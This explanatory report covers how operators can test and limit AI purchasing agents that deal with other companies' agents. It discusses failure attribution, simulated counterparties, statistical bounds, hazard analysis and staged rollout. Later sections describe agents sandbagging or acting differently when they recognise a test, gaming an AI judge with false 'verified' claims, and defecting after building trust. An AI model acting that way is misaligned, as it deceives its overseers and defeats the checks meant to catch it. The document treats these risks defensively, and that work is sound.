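Permissions also change, sometimes in the middle of a deal. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer whose agent may spend $20,000 on computer hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has no way to know that the agent is no longer authorized to pay that much.

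An agent's surroundings also change. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a booking agent passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it competes with dozens for the same scarce slots, and their tactics have adapted. Even if the agent is unchanged, the test no longer describes its working conditions. Such shifts may happen fast. Stein estimates that tools that let agents change things, rather than just read or analyse them, grew from 27 per cent of use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

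Providers could share their release plans, but nobody knows which products the hospital's suppliers will buy next year or what those suppliers' agents will have in memory by then.

### Withheld facts and facts that do not exist yet

The wholesaler knows its lowest price and is withholding it. But neither the wholesaler nor the hospital knows how the wholesaler's agent will negotiate with the hospital's new agent during a shortage if the two agents have never done so before.

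Disclosure can supply only facts that someone already has but is withholding. Even if the hospital received the other agent's instructions, model version and list of tools, it still would not know how the negotiation would turn out. For the same reason, Nugteren argues that providers cannot test their systems against every possible partner. Goemans and colleagues likewise argue that widespread use can produce collective abilities across a whole population of agents that nobody can predict by studying one model.

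The only way to create the missing facts is to run the agents together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the hospital uses four configurations of its agent, with different spending limits and instructions. It has 50 possible suppliers, and each supplier's agent exists in five versions. The number of pairings is

4 × 50 × 5 = 1,000.

Now suppose the hospital's agent deals with two suppliers at once, perhaps to compare their offers. There are 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 ways to choose two different suppliers. Each of the two agents can be in any of five versions, which gives 25 combinations for every choice. The number of cases is

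4 × 1,225 × 25 = 122,500.

With three suppliers, the number of cases rises to 9.8 million. If the hospital ran ten-minute tests one after another, the 1,000 pairings would take a week and the 122,500 two-supplier cases more than two years. These estimates assume one run of each test, although identical starting conditions can lead to different results. If one supplier then adds a new version, the hospital has 980 more two-supplier cases to consider.

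Computers can run tests in parallel, so time is a smaller obstacle than access to the suppliers' agents. The hospital doesn't have copies of them, so each supplier would have to take part in the tests or lend a copy, and has little reason to do so for a customer that may never buy anything. An operator can build imitations of its suppliers' agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real ones work.

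The calculation also exaggerates the task, because many of the cases would be alike, and disclosure can help to identify them. Suppose the 50 suppliers revealed that they use only five products between them, each in five versions. If every supplier configured its product in the same way, the 1,000 pairings would shrink to 100 and the 122,500 cases to 1,300. Suppliers will give their agents different instructions, so the reduction would be smaller. But an operator that can't test every case may still benefit considerably from learning which ones are probably duplicates.

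### Why operators learn slowly from failures

To learn from a problem it couldn't predict, an operator has to find out what went wrong and where. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures researchers use for this. Agent accuracy is how often an investigator or program correctly names the agent responsible for a failure. Step accuracy is how often it finds the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Finding the step is harder because one agent may have acted dozens of times.

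Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well AI systems could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Nugteren reports that even state-of-the-art systems identified the right agent only 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and marked 15 to 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. The answers the researchers used to score the AI systems were therefore sometimes a matter of judgement.

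Methods have improved since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores of 72.3 per cent for finding the agent and 50.0 per cent for finding the step, using a technique that first removes irrelevant details from the record. These gains are substantial, although scores from different experiments are not strictly comparable. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested several methods on a benchmark called Who&When, and all of them were still markedly worse at finding the step than the agent.

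Real investigations across companies are likely to be harder. In these experiments, the programs could read a transcript of the agents' work, whereas the hospital has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to recognise in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better analysis mainly helps investigators recognise the decisive step. It can't recover logs that another company refuses to share, or identify a faulty order when a thousand reasonable orders together caused a shortage.

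Mistaken attribution can also mislead an operator about how often its own agent fails. Suppose the hospital and its wholesaler have 100 failed orders in a year, of which the hospital's agent caused 20 and the wholesaler's 80. An investigator who identifies the right agent 72 per cent of the time will correctly attribute about 14 failures to the hospital's agent and wrongly attribute about 22 of the wholesaler's failures to it. The hospital's records will then show about 37 failures by its own agent, nearly twice the true number.

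The hospital might respond by restricting an agent that was working fairly well, while the larger problem at the wholesaler continues. The hospital's next assessment would also start from the wrong failure rate. Pooling experience with other hospitals would help, since one organisation may see only a few failures of each type. But Reid and colleagues note that companies often discover such failures internally and that concern for their reputation discourages them from reporting them.

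### Businesses already deal with strangers

A purchasing manager could object that none of this is new. The hospital never knew what the wholesaler's human salesperson had been told to charge, or how many other buyers would phone that day. It managed with contracts, references and a second supplier. The manager could add that nobody needs to predict every case. An insurer can estimate the number of crashes next year well enough to set its prices without knowing which drivers will crash.

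Reid and colleagues accept part of this objection. Organisations have long worked with imperfect people and unfamiliar firms, and many of their precautions also apply to agents. They can give each agent only the permissions it needs, require a second approval for important actions, keep audit trails and investigate suppliers before signing a contract. None of this requires an operator to understand how another company's agent works internally.

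The comparison with insurance is less secure, because it depends on accidents being mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each place one order a day, and each order has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong. On average, 100 orders go wrong. The standard deviation measures how far a day's total typically lies from that average. If n is the number of agents, p is the chance of an error and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation is

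√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)].

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10 orders, which a wholesaler could easily plan for. If ρ is only 0.1, it is about 315. Since a day can't have fewer than zero bad orders, a spread that wide around an average of 100 means many quiet days and a few very bad ones. Human buyers can also panic together, but they don't all receive the same faulty update overnight. An operator that doesn't know how many agents resemble its own has no good way to estimate ρ.

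Serious failures are harder to contain because agents act quickly, and two of them can complete a series of strange orders before anyone checks. An operator can slow them down by requiring approvals, but it then loses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Past experience is also a weaker guide to agents than to people. If the wholesaler replaces its sales team with an agent, the hospital's ten years of delivery records describe decisions by people who no longer make them. The hospital can build a new record of the agent's behavior, but it will have to decide after each major update to the agent how much of that record still applies.

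Nobody can punish an agent, but the hospital can still sue the wholesaler or buy elsewhere, and the wholesaler's managers have strong reasons to prevent that. Sanctions are much weaker in an open environment, where an agent that has cheated one customer can approach the next under a new name. The lack of sanctions against agents is therefore a strong reason for caution about unknown counterparties but a fairly weak one about an established supplier.

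The purchasing manager is largely right about narrow tasks under common rules. Reid and colleagues compare federated agents with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared international framework. The pilots don't need to know how the controllers in Singapore were trained. Similarly, the hospital might limit its agent to one type of glove from one wholesaler, at the contract price, up to 250 boxes a month, through a form with fixed units. The hospital would then not need to know most facts about the wholesaler's agent, because the most it could lose through even a serious mistake is a month's gloves.

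Such a limit protects the hospital better than it protects the care home, because 40 hospitals with the same reorder rule could each stay within 250 boxes and together still take 10,000 from the warehouse in one morning. A hospital that knew about the other 39 could order on a different day.

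## Testing interactions before launch and reading the results

An operator can obtain some of the missing facts by testing how its agent interacts with others before launch. Tests range from cheap exercises with a single agent to joint trials with other companies. Those that more closely resemble live use usually cost more.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
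|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | Wrong tool calls, broken rules, leaked data | Anything that depends on another agent's reply | Staff time to write test cases |
| The operator's agents together in a sandbox | Loops, lost information and conflicting actions | Outside agents with other aims | A working copy of the operator's systems |
| Faults injected at handoffs | Whether the system contains an error or passes it on | Faults that nobody thought to inject | Extra software and many repeated runs |
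| Simulated counterparties | Weak bargaining, openness to manipulation | Habits of real counterparties that the tester didn't imagine | Building a varied set of stand-ins |
| Joint testing with real counterparties | Mismatched terms, and how the actual agents react to each other | Organisations that didn't take part, and later versions | An agreement, a shared environment and staff at every organisation |

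IMDA suggests testing, among other things, whether an agent completes its whole task accurately, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools properly. The hospital can check all three by running its purchasing agent alone on past glove orders and comparing the agent's choices with what the clerks should have bought.

Even a test of one agent should last as long as the real job. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which language models that summarised meetings leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Newer models may do better, but Reid and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Yang and colleagues that models become much worse at withholding information as a conversation goes on, so an agent that keeps the hospital's budget secret for ten messages may reveal it in the sixtieth.

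In a sandbox, the hospital can run the purchasing agent with its other agents, such as one that counts stock and one that pays invoices. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a small action space, then expanding both as confidence grows. These tests need time because failures between agents often build up over many rounds. If the stock agent doesn't count deliveries in transit, the first order will look normal, and the storeroom will overflow only after a simulated fortnight.

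In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes a failure, such as making an agent unavailable, delaying a reply, corrupting a message or having two tools return contradictory results. The hospital might delay the wholesaler's confirmation by two hours to see whether its own agent waits, asks a clerk or orders the gloves again.

The same technique works on human reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes among requests awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. If a clerk finds 19 of 20 bad orders with plenty of time but only 12 during a normal morning, the hospital should not rely on that approval step until it has reduced the clerk's workload.

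### The joint evaluation gap

The hospital, the wholesaler and the haulier can each test their own agents in a sandbox, but none of them can test all the agents together, because each controls only its own. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. The whole system would remain untested even if every company tested its own part thoroughly.

When the companies involved are known, they can close much of the gap by connecting their agents to a shared test environment, with no real money or goods, and pooling the recordings. A single practice order would probably have exposed the confusion between boxes and cartons. Reid and colleagues suggest that agreements between companies could require such tests, and note that several projects are already building environments for them.

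Companies have reasons to limit what they share in these tests, though. If the hospital's agent could practise against the wholesaler's agent a thousand times, it could work out the lowest price the wholesaler would accept. The wholesaler might therefore send a version with different limits, which would make the test less realistic on price, the part that matters most to the hospital. In an open environment, an operator often has no specific counterparty to invite to a test.

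Operators can fall back on simulating the missing agents. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which could include copies of the operator's own agent, but they rate this below joint testing because it relies on the tester's assumptions. Copies are particularly poor for detecting misunderstandings. If the hospital's agent takes "200 units" to mean 200 boxes, a copy playing the wholesaler will probably take it the same way, so the test will pass even if the wholesaler's real agent would read it differently.

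Research on simulated customers suggests how misleading stand-ins can be. Two studies used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents, to compare real people with language models playing customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators. The simulated customers created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people said when they were dissatisfied.

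Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were also poorer substitutes for some groups of people than for others, and speakers of Indian English were among the groups they represented less well.

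These results rule out a simple correction, such as subtracting five points from every simulated score. They concern simulated people, and another company's agent may be easier to simulate with a language model because the agent is also built on one. But the tester still has to guess what instructions that company gave its agent.

An operator can vary its guesses. The hospital could build stand-ins on several companies' models and give them different aims, including dishonest ones. It could base some on past disputes with suppliers. A colleague who did not design the agent could write the rest, and the hospital could hold back a few of those until the final test.

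### Simulated markets and shared arenas

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS research conference in 2024, shows why some counterparties should stay hidden. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams submitted agents for text-based situations such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike. The teams could test their agents on public scenarios during development. The organisers then ran the final agents with unfamiliar partners in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen.

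The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the final tests, and only five clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline agent. Several teams said their agents had scored markedly higher during development. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios, but they do not give the size of the drop. Every agent also used Gemma 2, a small model that is weak by 2026 standards. The contest is therefore good evidence that practice scores can overstate how well agents will perform, but operators can't use it to estimate by how much.

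Operators can reuse the contest's design in their own tests. Its "visitor" scenarios placed the agent under test in a minority among unfamiliar agents, while its "resident" scenarios added a few unfamiliar agents to a group made up mostly of copies of the agent under test. The hospital could use a visitor scenario to represent its agent's first week among established suppliers. A resident scenario would be closer to a market in which most hospitals have bought the same purchasing agent.

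Changing the size of a market can also change the result. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility,

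U = V × F − P,

where V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants $10 of food and a restaurant with parking therefore gains $11 from a $9 meal with parking, and loses $9 if there is nowhere to park.

When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, total utility in one restaurant market fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A test with three suppliers would have been a poor guide to a market with a hundred. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their design contributed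 to the fall in utility. The models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than how much they varied.

Operators can copy techniques from newer arenas. *CEO Arena* (2026) replaces one company's agent in a simulated market while keeping the other agents and the random starting conditions the same. The hospital could compare two versions of its purchasing agent this way, so that a lucky run of cheap offers does not decide the result. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes following a market over many rounds, because agents and their users respond to earlier results.

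*Business Arena* (2026) runs agents on OpenClaw in a sealed environment and blocks their access to the simulation's code and database. Without that barrier, an agent could score well by reading the answers. The benchmark ranks recent models, such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, by their average final wealth over ten runs. Ten runs may be enough to compare typical performance, but operators can learn very little from them about rare failures.

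*When Agents Trade* (2025) comes closer to live use by giving trading agents real-time market information, but in daily summaries that financial experts have reviewed. An agent that has to find its own news will also encounter rumours and planted stories, so even a test on live data can give agents more reliable information than they would have in actual use.

### What a clean result proves

Richard and colleagues divide the case for deploying a system into a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weakest part for agents. The hospital may have excellent evidence that its agent handled 300 test orders, but it still has to explain why those orders resemble the ones the agent will place after launch. That is easier if the claim is narrow. The hospital can test whether "the agent orders the right quantity from these two suppliers through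 this form", but it would find "the agent buys gloves safely" almost impossible to support.

A claim about how often an agent fails also needs some arithmetic. Suppose that n independent test runs produce no failures, and let p be the true failure rate. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5 per cent:

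(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those runs would have been less than 5 per cent.

One per cent sounds small, but a wholesaler's sales agent might handle 10,000 interactions a day.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10,000 interactions |
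|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Up to 2,600 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

The table uses the exact formula for ten runs because 3/n is accurate only for larger numbers. The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound, and the wholesaler could have no failures at all, but 300 clean runs are also consistent with 100 failures a day. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, or 160 failures a day.

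It takes far more testing to show that a long chain of agents is reliable. If an order passes through 20 handoffs that each work 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that they all work is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one order in five goes wrong somewhere in the chain. For 99 per cent of orders to go through correctly, each handoff would have to work about 99.95 per cent of the time. Showing that would take about 6,000 test runs of each handoff without a failure.

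### How correlation and unfamiliar counterparties undo the arithmetic

The formula 3/n counts independent runs, and many test runs are close to being repeats. Suppose the wholesaler's 300 runs consist of ten scenarios that it ran 30 times each. Statisticians correct for such grouping by estimating an effective number of runs,

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 4 per cent. If every repeat gives the same result, ρ is 1 and the wholesaler has really run ten tests. Its upper bound is then 26 per cent.

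Tests run on the same day can also miss a fault that occurs only on some days. Suppose a fault in a shared data service occurs on one day in 100 and makes every interaction fail that day. If the wholesaler runs all 300 tests in one afternoon, they count as only one observation of this kind of fault, and there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail. After launch, failures average 100 a day, which the bound allows, but they occur as 10,000 failures on a single day.

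Correlation has a different effect on the chain of 20 handoffs. The whole chain works 99 per cent of the time if a shared fault makes all the handoffs fail together, but only 80 per cent of the time if no two ever fail on the same order. An operator that knows only the reliability of each handoff can't tell where in that range the chain falls. A chain that works more often isn't necessarily safer, because handoffs that all fail together can't catch each other's mistakes.

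If the test counterparties are unrepresentative, running more tests with them won't correct the error. Suppose that 5 per cent of the wholesaler's real interactions are with a type of agent that was missing from the tests, and that half of these go wrong. The wholesaler will have 250 failures a day from these interactions, although its 300 clean runs gave an upper bound of 100. Running 30,000 tests with the same stand-ins would lower the calculated bound to one failure a day, but the 250 actual failures would continue.

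One unfamiliar participant can similarly make a whole chain unreliable. If 19 handoffs each work 99 per cent of the time and the twentieth goes to a new agent that correctly interprets only 70 per cent of requests, the whole chain works 58 per cent of the time.

A regulator therefore learns little from the number of runs alone, and should also ask how many different scenarios and counterparties the tests included, which models the stand-ins used, and over how many days the operator ran the tests. Ten thousand runs against one simulated supplier deserve less weight than a few hundred runs against fifty simulated suppliers.

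### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

Operators often use another language model to judge whether each run succeeded, because people can't read thousands of transcripts. Reid and colleagues warn that such a judge may make the same errors as the agent or agree with it too readily. They cite a study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models recognise and favour their own output.

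Suppose the hospital's agent orders the wrong quantity in six of 300 tests because it reads "units" as boxes. A judge that overlooks each mistake independently 20 per cent of the time would almost certainly catch at least one. But if the judge also reads "units" as boxes, it will approve all six orders, and the hospital will record no errors.

An operator can measure this weakness by planting failures it already knows about. If the judge detects a share d of them, the upper bound after a clean test becomes

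3 ÷ (n × d).

If the judge finds only half the planted failures, the bound for 300 runs rises from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. This correction works only if the planted failures are similar to the real ones, so some should come from actual disputes. Where possible, the operator should also check results without a language model. For example, a short program can compare the number of boxes on an invoice with the number the ward requested, and a well-written explanation won't affect its result.

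If the operator uses the judge's scores to improve the agent, the agent may learn to get high scores instead of doing the job, for instance by adding a confident note that it has "verified all quantities". The operator can guard against this by keeping a separate judge, or a set of cases marked by people, for the final test.

### Agents that behave differently in a test

Reid and colleagues warn that a counterparty's agent may behave well in a sandbox but differently after launch, when its incentives have changed. They add that it may hide an ability during testing, and cite research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can deliberately underperform in evaluations.

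The operator's own agent can cause the same difficulty if its model recognises that it is being tested. Invented company names, round prices and suppliers that answer instantly could all reveal the test. The agent might then ask for approval before every large order in the sandbox but skip that step after launch. Repeating the test would not help, because each run would contain the same clues.

This problem affects some conclusions more than others. Reid and colleagues distinguish between an agent's capability, which is what it can do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do under real conditions. If the hospital's agent exceeds its spending limit in a test, the hospital learns that the limit doesn't hold, whether or not the agent recognised the test. If the agent never tries to exceed it, the hospital learns much less about what the agent will do after launch.

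More realistic tests reduce the difference between the agent's behaviour in testing and in live work. The hospital can replay real orders with their original spelling mistakes and delays, using the same interface as in live work. It can also have the agent draft orders for a few weeks while clerks still place them, then compare the drafts with the agent's test behaviour. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since the model might treat both situations as tests. Tests of restrictions outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks any order above the limit, are the safest to rely on because these restrictions don't depend on how the agent behaves.

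Test results can also become outdated, so Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions that invalidate them and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The hospital might treat its results as invalid whenever the model changes or a new supplier joins. Between those events, it could rerun the same 50 orders every month. Reid and colleagues suggest an internal baseline like this because it shows whether the agent has changed, even when the market has changed too. The hospital would need to update the tests that represent the market separately.

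### Analysing hazards without probabilities

Operators can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers developed for safety-critical industries, to work out how something could go wrong even when they can't estimate how often it will. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that STPA treats accidents as a loss of control over a system, which can happen even when every component behaves as intended. The method is therefore well suited to agents that have all passed their individual tests.

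The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that people want to prevent, and hazards, the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. Next, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some situation. Finally, the analyst describes scenarios that could produce each unsafe action and sets constraints to prevent them.

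*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst assumes worst-case conditions and asks only whether the action could then cause a hazard, so the method needs no estimate of likelihood.

For the hospital, one loss is that patients or care-home residents go without gloves. One hazard is that the hospital has too few gloves, and another is that it has taken far more than it needs from a limited supply. A clerk controls the purchasing agent, which controls the ordering service. The stock count and the wholesaler's confirmations provide feedback. The control action to examine is "place an order".

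| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Possible scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent doesn't order when stock is low | The count includes boxes that have passed their expiry date | Stock below a week's use must alert a clerk, whatever the agent does |
| Wrong in itself | The agent orders 2,000 boxes instead of 200 | The wholesaler counts in cartons | Every order must state the number of boxes, and the ordering service must block anything above 250 without approval |
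| Badly timed | The agent orders again before the first order is confirmed | The confirmation is late and the agent assumes that the order failed | The agent must not reorder while an earlier order is unresolved |
| Wrong length of time | The agent keeps ordering at emergency levels after an outbreak ends | Nobody gave the emergency instruction an end date | Emergency ordering must stop after seven days unless a manager renews it |

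Each row also suggests a test. To check the third row, the hospital can delay a confirmation and see whether the ordering service blocks a second order. STPA can therefore help an operator choose which faults to inject, rather than defaulting to those that are easy to produce.

The constraints should be worded so that the operator can check whether they have been met. One example in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The aim is sensible, but an operator rarely knows a model's actual capabilities, so it can't tell whether it has met this requirement. By contrast, the hospital can check in a minute whether a limit of 250 boxes has been kept.

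STPA doesn't estimate whether a late confirmation is more likely than a mix-up over cartons, so the hospital can't use it to rank the two by risk or decide how much to spend on preventing either. STPA also depends on what the analysts can imagine. A team that doesn't know about the cartons would probably leave the mix-up out of its analysis, much as it would leave it out of a simulation.

The greatest difficulty is that STPA requires the analyst to identify a controller. Barrett and colleagues say that their own framework does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or with no single controller. The hospital can impose constraints on its purchasing agent, but it can only ask the wholesaler to do the same, and it cannot enforce a limit on the combined orders of all the wholesaler's customers.

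## Deciding on limits when estimates are missing, with a worked example

An operator may finish its tests and hazard analysis without a good estimate of how often its agent will fail or how far a failure would spread, and must still decide what to do. It can refuse to use the agent, narrow what the agent may do, cap the loss the agent could cause, or start small and learn, and it can combine the last three.

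### What speaks for each choice

Refusal makes sense when a single failure would be intolerable and the operator could neither contain nor reverse it. IMDA, for example, advises against using OpenClaw in its default form in critical systems that handle money or sensitive data. An operator can refuse without estimating likelihood, but someone still has to do the work. If clerks get one order in 100 wrong, keeping the agent out preserves that error rate. The operator should also state what would lead it to reconsider. Dayos, the software firm that bars its IT agent from handling security changes, plans to reconsider some of those tasks once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in live use.

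Narrowing the agent can remove a hazard completely. An agent that can't change suppliers' bank details can't redirect payments that way, however often someone fools it. Reid and colleagues advise operators to check what all their agents could do together. An agent that can register suppliers may be harmless until another agent can pay them. Narrowing also makes an agent less flexible, and at some point ordinary software could do the remaining work more cheaply and predictably.

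Approving an agent's plans one by one, as Reid and colleagues suggest, would let an operator keep a more flexible agent. For a negotiation, the reviewer could approve bounds rather than fixed steps, such as "up to 40 alternators, at no more than $110 each, from these three suppliers, by Friday". The agent could then bargain within those bounds, and software outside the model could check the final order against them. A reviewer would still have to spend time on every plan.

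A cap limits how severe a failure can be when its likelihood is unknown. If a company can afford the largest loss the cap allows, it can start without a precise failure rate. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it calls its tools. They warn that the right thresholds are hard to find. A low limit interrupts ordinary work, and a high one gives little protection. A cap restricts only what it counts, so an agent within its spending limit can still reveal confidential information.

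Starting small is the only one of these choices that produces evidence about real counterparties. IMDA recommends a gradual release with continuous monitoring because nobody can anticipate every risk. This resembles the apprenticeship that Reid and colleagues suggest, except that nobody can penalize an agent. An apprentice who might lose the job has a reason to stay careful after supervision ends, but an operator can't rely on that with an agent, so a named person has to answer for each increase in its authority.

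A good record on small orders can also mislead an operator about its counterparties. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and then defects when the stakes are highest. A supplier's agent that deals fairly on $200 orders may not do so on $5,000 orders.

### A purchasing agent in a marketplace

The following case is invented. A chain of car repair workshops wants an agent to buy spare parts in an online marketplace. Suppliers' agents quote prices there, and some scarce parts go to the highest bidder. The agent would place 100 orders a day, worth $1,200 each on average. The payment system rejects any order above $5,000.

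The company marks each main entry in its assessment as known, assumed or unknown. An entry is known if a record or a direct test supports it. It is assumed if the company has chosen a figure and can give reasons for it. The rest are unknown, and the company gives them no number.

| Entry | Value | Status | Basis or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | 100 orders a day, 3,000 in a 30-day month | Known | Last year's purchasing records |
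| Average order | $1,200 | Known | The same records |
| Largest payment for one order | $5,000 | Known | Staff tried to exceed it and the payment system refused |
| Failure rate on orders like those in the tests | At most 0.5% | Assumed | 600 clean test runs, if they were independent and realistic |
| Time until staff notice a fault that affects every order | Two days | Assumed | Workshops usually report wrong parts on delivery |
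| Chance of such a fault | None given | Unknown | The tests ran for only one week |
| Suppliers' agents | None given | Unknown | Suppliers don't disclose their models or instructions |
| Other buyers that use the same agent | None given | Unknown | The agent's provider won't say |
| Harm to buyers who lose a bid | None given | Unknown | The marketplace doesn't identify them |

With the 3/n rule for clean test results, 600 runs give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the company could expect 15 bad orders in a month of 3,000. If every one of them were at the $5,000 cap, they would be worth

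15 × $5,000 = $75,000.

This is about 2 per cent of the $3.6 million the company spends on parts each month. At the average price, 15 bad orders would be worth only $18,000. But 15 is an average, and if the true failure rate were exactly 0.5 per cent, about one month in 12 would have more than 20 bad orders.

The calculation changes if the orders fail together. Suppose that a faulty update makes the agent misread every request, and that nobody notices for two days. If each order reaches the cap, the total is

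100 × 2 × $5,000 = $1,000,000.

That is more than 13 times the monthly figure, and the 600 clean runs are poor evidence against it because they all took place before the update. The loss could even exceed $1,000,000, because that figure assumes the faulty agent places its usual 100 orders a day. An agent that overlooks confirmations could repeat its orders and place 1,000 in an afternoon.

The company therefore adds a daily spending limit of $150,000 and obtains a right to cancel any order within 24 hours. However many orders the agent places, the two-day exposure falls to

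2 × $150,000 = $300,000.

If staff discover the fault at the end of the second day, they can still cancel that day's orders, which make up half of the total. It is too late to cancel the other $150,000 in orders.

More generally, let L be the daily limit, T the number of days until staff notice the fault, and W the cancellation period in days. The exposure is L × T. If T is longer than W, the part that the company can no longer cancel is L × (T − W).

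| Staff notice after | Exposure | Still cancellable | Past cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| 2 days | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 7 days | $1,050,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |
| 14 days | $2,100,000 | $150,000 | $1,950,000 |

The company would gain more from noticing faults sooner than from lowering the limit. If staff checked orders within a day, they could cancel all the bad ones. If the company halved the limit to $75,000, a two-day fault would still leave $75,000 of bad orders that staff could no longer cancel, and the limit would block more than a third of the agent's normal purchases. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of its agent's automatic actions every two weeks. That suits password resets, which are easy to undo, but would be far too infrequent for spare parts orders.

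The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. If it reset at midnight, a fault that lasted from noon on Monday to noon on Wednesday could use up three days' allowances, or $450,000. Orders average $120,000 a day, so a busy day could reach the limit without any fault. The remaining orders should then wait for a person to look at them.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The company could start with a tenth of the planned volume and lower limits.

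| Stage | Orders a day | Daily limit | Two-day exposure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 40 | $60,000 | $120,000 | 30 days |
| 3 | 100 | $150,000 | $300,000 | Until something reopens the assessment |

If none of the 300 orders in stage 1 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. This bound is weaker than the 0.5 per cent from the tests, but it comes from real suppliers. If no orders fail in stage 2 either, the company will have completed 1,500 live orders and the bound will fall to 0.2 per cent.

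Before seeing any results, the company should decide which failures would stop the agent from moving up. Otherwise, a manager who wants the agent to succeed can explain away almost any failure. The company might accept a duplicate order for oil filters but not an order from a supplier it has banned. Allowing no failures at all would be strict, since even an agent that fails once in 1,000 orders has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure during stage 1.

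The two early stages may miss a correlated fault. If a shared data service breaks down on one day in 100, there is a 55 per cent chance that it works throughout the 60 days. The company therefore needs the daily limit in stage 3 even if no faults appear in the first two stages.

The company can then ask how often a large fault would have to occur before the agent was no longer worth using. If the agent saves $300,000 a year and each two-day fault costs the $150,000 that can no longer be cancelled, two such faults a year would wipe out the saving. The managers don't know the real frequency, but they may be able to agree on whether two a year is plausible. If the agent saved only $30,000 a year, one fault in five years would be enough, and 60 days of live orders could not rule that out.

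### What the sums leave out

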